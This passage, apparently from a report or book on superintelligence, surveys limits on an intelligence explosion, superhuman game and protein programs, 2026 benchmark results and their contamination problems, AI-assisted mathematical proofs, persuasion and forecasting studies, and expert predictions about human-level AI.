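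In a note on the website of METR (2026), which tests AI systems, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call their calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but find none of them overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How an acceleration could stop or stay narrow

The loop can weaken if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use 50 units of computing. If AI makes the second step 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes almost twice as efficient. Further improvements to that step can save at most another half unit. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a *growth spurt*. They expect AI to help most with steps where it can check its results easily, so such spurts seem likely.

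Better software may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent advances in AI software have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, AI ability would stop improving if the supply of computers stopped growing, no matter how much a superintelligent programmer improved the software.

Finally, machines could get better at AI research without getting much better at anything else, which is the problem of correlation that Chalmers described. A system could learn to make programs run faster by trying thousands of changes a day, but it could not learn to treat a rare disease or end a war that way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that progress in the near future is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities than in broad ones. They add that the acceleration could spread to broad abilities,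 for example if a system discovered a way for machines to learn new skills from much less data.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

Machines could become superintelligent even without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: making existing systems larger, finding new kinds of AI, combining large numbers of AI agents, and having AI improve itself. Only the last requires machines to do the research. People could pursue the other three for decades, just as they have spent decades improving aircraft and computers.

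Growth in computing power gives a sense of how far AI might improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on computing, and better software makes that computing about three times as effective. Together, these multiply useful computing power by about ten a year, or ten billion over a decade. Intelligence might grow much more slowly. If each equal gain in ability took ten times as much computing as the one before, AI would make only one such gain a year. But even steady growth could pass the human level and continue far beyond it.

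Genewein and colleagues also discuss frictions that could slow or stop progress. Companies may run out of good training data, though systems might produce more by practising in simulations. More advanced systems may need much more computing power, and current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. Laws could also restrict what companies build or how they use it. Growth that meets such frictions usually follows an S-shaped curve, which rises faster and faster at first and then levels off. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when progress in AI research would level off.

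How capable machines become before their growth levels off matters more than whether it levels off. Growth that stopped when machines were a thousand times as capable as people would still produce a superintelligence. If their skill at AI research doubled in a month and then stopped improving, that would be remarkable, but they might still be worse than an ordinary doctor at treating patients.

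## Machines that surpass people at a single task

Nobody has yet built the machines that an intelligence explosion would need, but people have already competed against machines. If a machine beats the world's best person at a task, then it is possible to do that task better than the best human. Contests also avoid disputes about what intelligence is, because the rules and scoring are set in advance.

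### Chess and Go

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. Each side won one of the first two games, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the last. Kasparov had won their first match, in 1996, by 4 to 2.

Deep Blue relied mainly on calculation. It examined about 200 million positions a second, working through possible moves, the opponent's replies and the replies to those. It scored the positions it reached using rules its engineers and chess advisers had worked out for factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. It then chose the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well.

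AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that six games are too few to show who was stronger overall. By its account, chess programs overtook people in 2006, when a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902. Kasparov, the highest-rated person, had 2851.

Go was harder for computers than chess. Its board has 361 points, so the possible continuations multiply too quickly for Deep Blue's kind of search, and nobody had found good rules for scoring a position. AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, learned to judge positions instead. Its engineers trained one neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. They trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo's search used the first network to choose which moves to examine and the second to help evaluate the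 resulting positions.

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the expert commentators and turned out to be very strong. Genewein and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw this "creative and beautiful" move. Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, after which AlphaGo played badly.

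AlphaGo had first learned from human games, so its strength might have depended on human ideas. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and random moves. It played against itself, using a search to choose each move, and its network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

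A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. It became much stronger than any human player without using anything people had learned in more than two thousand years of studying Go.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

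DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known case outside games. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In a competition called CASP, research groups try to predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. In 2020, the typical error in AlphaFold's predictions of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best group's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

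AlphaFold competed against other programs, some of them guided by experts, rather than against unaided people, who cannot work out a protein's shape in their heads. It learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over several decades, so it depended on human work in a way that AlphaGo Zero did not. AlphaFold is therefore poor evidence of how far a machine can exceed human thinking, but it shows that success at a narrow task can matter outside games. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

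### How far ahead chess programs are

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, a player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If a program's rating is 750 points above the world champion's, the difference D divided by 400 is 1.875, and 10 to that power is about 75. The champion's expected score is therefore 1/76, or about 1.3 per cent. In a match of 100 games, the champion could expect two or three draws and no wins. A strong club player rated about 2130 would have the same expected score against Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882, the highest rating any person has reached.

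AI Impacts reports that the top chess program had a rating of 3558 in July 2020. That is 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's record, and a player at Carlsen's record rating would have an expected score of 2 per cent against it.

These figures are less exact than they look, because programs and people are on separate rating lists, each based mostly on games within its own group. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs, but it would widen the apparent gap between programs and people. The champion would lose heavily even if the true gap were 550 points instead of 750, with an expected score of about 4 per cent. If the gap were 950, the expected score would be about 0.4 per cent.

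### How long machines took to overtake people

AI Impacts has also studied how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players, or across a similar range:

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the best human rating (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner (by 1987) | Above the best player (2017) | More than 30 years |
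| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Labelling photographs from ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The last two rows come from summaries by AI Impacts (2020). The starting date for chess is uncertain because it comes from an unsourced graph by Moravec. Later dates are more certain. According to the forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on a Swedish rating list had 1631 points in 1984, and a program passed the human level in 2005, a year before AI Impacts' date.

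The histories of chess and Go are evidence against the idea that AI will go from poor performer to genius almost at once, which some people expect because human brains are so similar. A beginner at chess has a rating of about 800, so the human range covers more than 2,000 points, three times the lead that programs had in 2020 over Carlsen's record. A machine that has just reached beginner level at some task may therefore still be far from matching the best humans.

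Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the top of the human range. By AI Impacts' figures, they gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit to chess performance.

The number of years also depends on how much money and computing power researchers have, and on when they find the right method. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after a day and a half of training. Companies now spend far more on AI than anyone spent on chess programs in the 1970s, so a task that would have taken decades then may take less time now.

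### Better ideas or faster calculation

A machine could win at chess through faster calculation alone, which would be evidence for speed superintelligence but not for quality superintelligence. Deep Blue's victory depended heavily on speed, while later improvements in chess programs came more from software. The forum post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish, a leading program, and attributed 30 to 50 per cent of the progress in ratings to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

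AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaGo Zero, is stronger evidence of quality. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won by judging relatively few positions well, which is closer to how a grandmaster plays. It did not use less computing, however, because its network did much more arithmetic for each position.

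AlphaZero also rediscovered much of what people know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the activity of its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. Their method had four main steps:

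1. They compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the network's activity that told them apart. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.
2. They used example positions to teach the concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the concept only if the student then did better on new examples.
3. They kept only concepts that fitted the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games better than its activity during human games.
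4. They tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the remaining concepts.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
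| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts and got worse on 2. In one of the example positions, most players would use a rook to continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and seems to let Black recover, but it was the only one that kept White's advantage.

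Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, and the study had no comparison group studying ordinary positions to help rule this out. But if they did learn the concepts, AlphaZero's advantage was partly in its ideas, since the grandmasters used them without calculating any faster. The study cannot show that AlphaZero has ideas beyond human understanding, because the researchers selected concepts that seemed teachable.

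Professional Go players seem to have learned from machines too. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory and then stayed high, close to the level of a strong Go program. However, the rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. The measure also describes style of play, which players can adopt from a machine without becoming as strong as it is.

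### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Even in Go, programs that play far better than people can still be unreliable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its moves. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

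Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by exploiting one weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned to use this tactic without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

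More calculation did not solve the problem. The adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo did ten million steps of search before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice against the trick.** KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training. The improved program defended well against the original adversary, but a new one won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo did 65,536 steps of search per move.
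- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81 per cent of games at a lower search setting, after less than 5 per cent as much training.
- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type that most language models use. It had the same weakness.

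The defences made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness, though Go programs may have improved further since May 2024. People have blind spots too, and these are harder to find because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion. But a person can explain the ring trick to a novice in a few minutes, while KataGo still lost to new versions of it after training on many examples. A machine can therefore beat every champion and still lack a simple idea that amateurs understand.

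### From one task to general ability

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue proved him wrong, since it could not play Go or hold a conversation, and engineers had to move its pieces for it. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaGo or AlphaFold as superintelligence because each surpasses people in only one domain.

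In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec described a related problem, now called *Moravec's paradox*. Computers could do well at draughts and intelligence tests, but it was very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He argued that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years improving animals' senses and movement, while abstract reasoning was recent. In his view, people find seeing and walking easy only because their brains are so good at them. When AlphaGo played Lee, a member of DeepMind's team placed its stones on the board.

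If Moravec was right, people's results at chess are a poor guide to how close they are to the limit of what is possible at other tasks. Natural selection never favoured good chess players as such, so it is not surprising that people play far below the limit. They may be closer to it in skills that mattered to their ancestors, such as catching a ball or reading a face.

Games also suit machines because they have exact rules and a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself and learn from every result at almost no risk. A diplomat cannot practise on millions of peace talks, real or realistically simulated. AlphaFold could not learn by playing against itself, but it had a large collection of correct answers and an exact way to measure its errors.

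The methods behind these programs work on more tasks than any one program does. AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though engineers trained a separate network for each. Similar trial-and-error learning now helps train language models in mathematics and programming, where computers can often check the answers. This kind of learning is harder to use for work such as running a school, where people disagree about what counts as success.

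## General-purpose systems tested against people

AlphaGo could only play Go, but the language models that companies sell today can write programs, prove theorems, play unfamiliar games and argue about politics. When researchers compare such a system with people, who wins can depend on which people they test, how much time they allow and which tools they permit.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

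In 2019 Chollet published the first of a series of tests called ARC-AGI. They measure how well someone handles a new kind of problem, so they use simple shapes and require no specialist knowledge. Each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two of them. People can therefore collectively solve the whole set, but a typical person would probably miss some puzzles.

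The winning program in the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on unpublished puzzles in December 2026, and that the best reached 91.25 per cent. Commercial models scored slightly higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026, according to *Results*, a list from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

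ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the organisers tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions, with a limit of 30 minutes per game. Ten newcomers tried each game, and the organisers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

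The human baseline for each level is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranked player among those who completed it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, gives the example of the third-best of five finishers. A model that needs no more actions than this gets full marks. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets about a quarter of the marks. The baseline excludes people who never finished the level, so it is harder to match than the average player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

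In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two very different results for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with another. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Later models show similar gaps:

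| Model, month tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, so memory seems to have mattered much more than extra thinking. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because it tests them all under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier OpenAI model scored on the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

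The adapter seems to make the comparison with people fairer, because a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago without having to reconstruct it from notes. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra cost much more than the people, however. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about 19,000 dollars for 55 games, or roughly 340 dollars each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than 18 dollars a game. The foundation declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people do has neither. The foundation is preparing a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

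### Two measures that ran out of hard tasks

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after an audit led it to fix errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4 in September, and Epoch declared it saturated.

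The closest comparison with people is a contest Epoch held in 2025 on easier FrontierMath problems. About 40 mathematics students and experts worked in eight teams for four and a half hours. The average team solved about 19 per cent of the problems, and the teams together solved about 35 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini, a much weaker model than Astra, solved 22 per cent. The teams had little time and the problems came from many fields, so the contest does not show what a specialist could do in a month with a problem in her own field.

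METR measures something closer to ordinary work, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Its method has three steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in programming and related computer work, and METR records or estimates how long each takes them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people need. The model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

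The curve has roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model would complete 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean one can safely leave the model to do a day's work unsupervised.

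GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR's table of January 2026 gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. When the model succeeds at nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

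The human times also depend on who does METR's tasks. In its original 2025 study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix faults in it. A model with a horizon of several hours by the contractors' times might therefore only handle tasks that a maintainer finishes in under an hour.

### Have the models seen the answers?

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that scores on such tests show general ability. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include a published test's questions and answers. A model could then score well by remembering the answers, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

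Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects. The model receives the program and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

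Remembering a solution raises a model's score, while a test that rejects a correct repair lowers it. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, so even a perfect programmer might fail 16 per cent of the benchmark if she did not know its quirks. Since the best models already scored about 80 per cent, a few more points might have come from memory as easily as from skill.

A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code from companies to reduce contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at release, compared with over 70 per cent for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the drop reflects longer and harder tasks, so the two scores do not show how much of the success on SWE-bench Verified came from memorisation.

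They also argue that companies optimise for the tests themselves. They base this on *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Even if all the versions were equally good, one would score highest by luck.

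Keeping the questions secret does not entirely solve this problem. Nobody should have seen the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games outside the organisers' tests, but a company can train a model on thousands of similar games. Claude Opus 5 raised the record on the standard harness from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent in July 2026, and The Decoder suggested targeted training as one plausible reason. *ARC Prize 2025* had already concluded that models reason well mainly about subjects their training covers, and called this a new form of contamination. People also improve with practice, so a model trained on similar games has still learned a skill, but that skill may not extend to other kinds of problems.

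Landgrebe and Smith concede that a flawed benchmark does not prove that an ability is missing. They predict that machines will fail on material they were not trained on. Unsolved problems are a better test of this prediction because there are no known answers for a machine to memorize.

### Problems nobody had solved

A problem listed as "open" may already have a published solution that was overlooked. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers, and that "open" on his website only meant he did not know of a solution. Finding those papers was useful, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could do new mathematics.

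The evidence improved in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. Another AI system, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous and knew of no earlier solution in the literature. The result was still modest, because many Erdős problems had received little attention from experts.

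The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is at the other extreme. It concerns how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and are almost always wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper.

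Lean can confirm that each step follows from the ones before it, but people must still check that the code states the right problem and uses no hidden assumptions, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. A day later, two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. They ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

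This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, though people may not understand it for some time. By late November the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

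Claude also had help from Alpöge, who steered it towards a promising approach, though he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Together they did what earlier mathematicians had not managed, but the result doesn't show what Claude would have done without him, or what he might have achieved with a large team of colleagues.

Other claims from 2026 have weaker support. Genewein and colleagues mention several of them:

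| Problem | What was claimed | Status in their account |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force | A proof that a solution can break down in finite time | OpenAI's own report |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers | A proof in Lean | Proposed |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how hard certain problems are for computers | Refutations | Candidates only |

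The Riemann proof alone refutes a broad version of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. No training text contained a valid proof, so Claude could not have helped find one by recalling it. But mathematics has exact rules, and their theory is mainly about systems that lack such rules, such as conversations and societies. Tests that involve human behaviour are more relevant to it.

### Persuasion and forecasting

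In June 2026 researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI systems with people who persuade others for a living or in competitions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that the systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

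The study is a preprint, and other researchers may not get the same results. But its human baseline is much more demanding than a group of ordinary volunteers, and it tests social skill, which Bostrom included in his definition of superintelligence. Persuading a stranger is only part of that skill. A diplomat also has to decide what to ask for and keep the other side's trust for years.

Forecasting tournaments make contamination almost impossible, because the answers do not exist when contestants submit their predictions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 on its test, ForecastBench, while the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). ForecastBench's scores are half what Tetlock's version would give for the same forecasts, so always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25 rather than 0.5. Leading models had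 already overtaken the typical member of the public. In the 2025 summer tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, a system from the company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

These results are better than those of ordinary people but worse than those of the best forecasters. They date from 2025, so they show the least that AI could do by then and are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. They are also evidence against the idea that a program cannot handle events that differ from its training data. A model that predicts elections and wars better than most people must have learned something that applies to new cases, even though it has no complete model of society.

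### Work that still needs people

AI systems do less well on open-ended work than on questions with clear answers. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

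This test is hard to dismiss as too narrow, because the agents had to decide which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant. But it covered only two cases. The judges had already spent months on the same questions and may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Human researchers also have many papers rejected, so it would help to know how often a capable doctoral student would have passed.

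OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to OpenAI's figures from September 2026, as reported by Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an older model from another company, but METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. An employee's request often leaves out things that colleagues would know, so an agent may need help even when it has the technical skill.

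Reliability is another problem. In November 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on questions that require finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5 per cent of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This standard is stricter than answering correctly once, but it would matter to an employer who relies on the figures. Without results from human analysts, nobody can say whether people would be more consistent.

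The same model did worse at some household jobs. The company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model could practise a task five times before attempting it in new rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first and could play a toy piano, but that no model got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack. The test had no human baseline. Most adults could easily do both jobs with their own hands, but operating a robot through code is harder, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap.

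### Why the abilities are jagged

A machine that can do hard things may not be able to do easy ones, whereas a person who can do research mathematics can nearly always load a washing machine. Language models learn from text and from practice with checkable answers, and mathematics and programming offer plenty of both. Text rarely describes a towel's position in a robot's hand, and practising with real towels is slow. Good judgement about research is also hard to practise, because it may take years to find out whether an idea was worth pursuing.

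Uneven abilities matter most when a job has many parts. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a system does each correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and the system never detects them, it completes the project correctly only 36 per cent of the time. If there is one step it cannot do at all, it never completes the project by itself. A person who takes over at that step may be able to complete it, so a system can be better than people at most of the steps and still be unable to replace them.

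Average scores can be misleading. A system could beat every expert at 95 tasks out of 100, fail completely at the other five, and still have an average that looks superhuman. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to be much better than humans in practically every field, so its worst results matter as much as its best. Researchers would learn little about those weak results from more tests of mathematics and programming. They also tend to choose tasks that are short and easy to score, which are often the ones machines can practise most.

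The results of 2026 therefore support the conclusion that AI outperforms people at many intellectual tasks, and leading experts at some, but they do not yet support that conclusion for nearly all intellectual tasks. Failures at laundry are weak evidence against broad intellectual superiority, because they partly reflect poor control of a robot's hands. Failures of research judgement matter more, since a superintelligence would need that judgement to run a laboratory or improve its own design. But the direct evidence of such failures comes from two case studies with models that companies had already replaced by November. A larger trial with current models, in which judges assessed work without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it, would be much more informative than another perfect score on a puzzle game.

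## Expert predictions and surveys

Tests can only measure machines that already exist, so people have long asked experts about machines that nobody has built yet. Experts have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the early years of the field. More recently, researchers have surveyed AI specialists, sometimes thousands at a time.

### Forecasts with dates

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. This had not happened by 1985, when the best AI programs gave advice on narrow subjects, such as which parts a customer's computer order needed, and none could clean an office. Good wrote in his 1965 paper arguing for an intelligence explosion that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised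 if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom made a case in a 1998 paper for superhuman AI by about 2033, relying heavily on the growth of computing power.

Simon and Good were both wrong, but Simon's mistake was worse because he left no room for doubt. Someone who says an event is slightly more likely than not should expect to be wrong almost half the time, so one miss is weak evidence against Good's judgement. The other two deadlines have not passed. Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately because one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent.

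### What a missed date counts against

In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline, so anyone who concluded in 1968 that computers could never beat the champion would have been wrong. Turing's forecast about the imitation game also came true late.

A missed date can also be evidence against the method a forecaster expected to work. Simon expected success from programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but twenty years of work on them fell far short of his predictions. Bostrom misjudged the method too, so if superintelligence does arrive by 2033, his paper will have been right about the date partly for the wrong reasons. He expected engineers to borrow the brain's learning rules, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know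 enough by about 2012. He thought backpropagation, a procedure for adjusting the weights in a neural network, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Engineers now use it to train the largest language models, while neuroscientists still do not know how the brain learns.

Failure to build human-level AI is evidence that it can't be built only if people had what they needed to build it. Bostrom argued that early researchers lacked the computing power. Their computers did about a million operations a second, 100 million times fewer than the lowest estimate he used for the brain. Supercomputers later passed that estimate, so weak hardware could no longer explain failure. Another fifty years without progress would then have been a serious reason to doubt that people could build human-level AI, but progress sped up instead.

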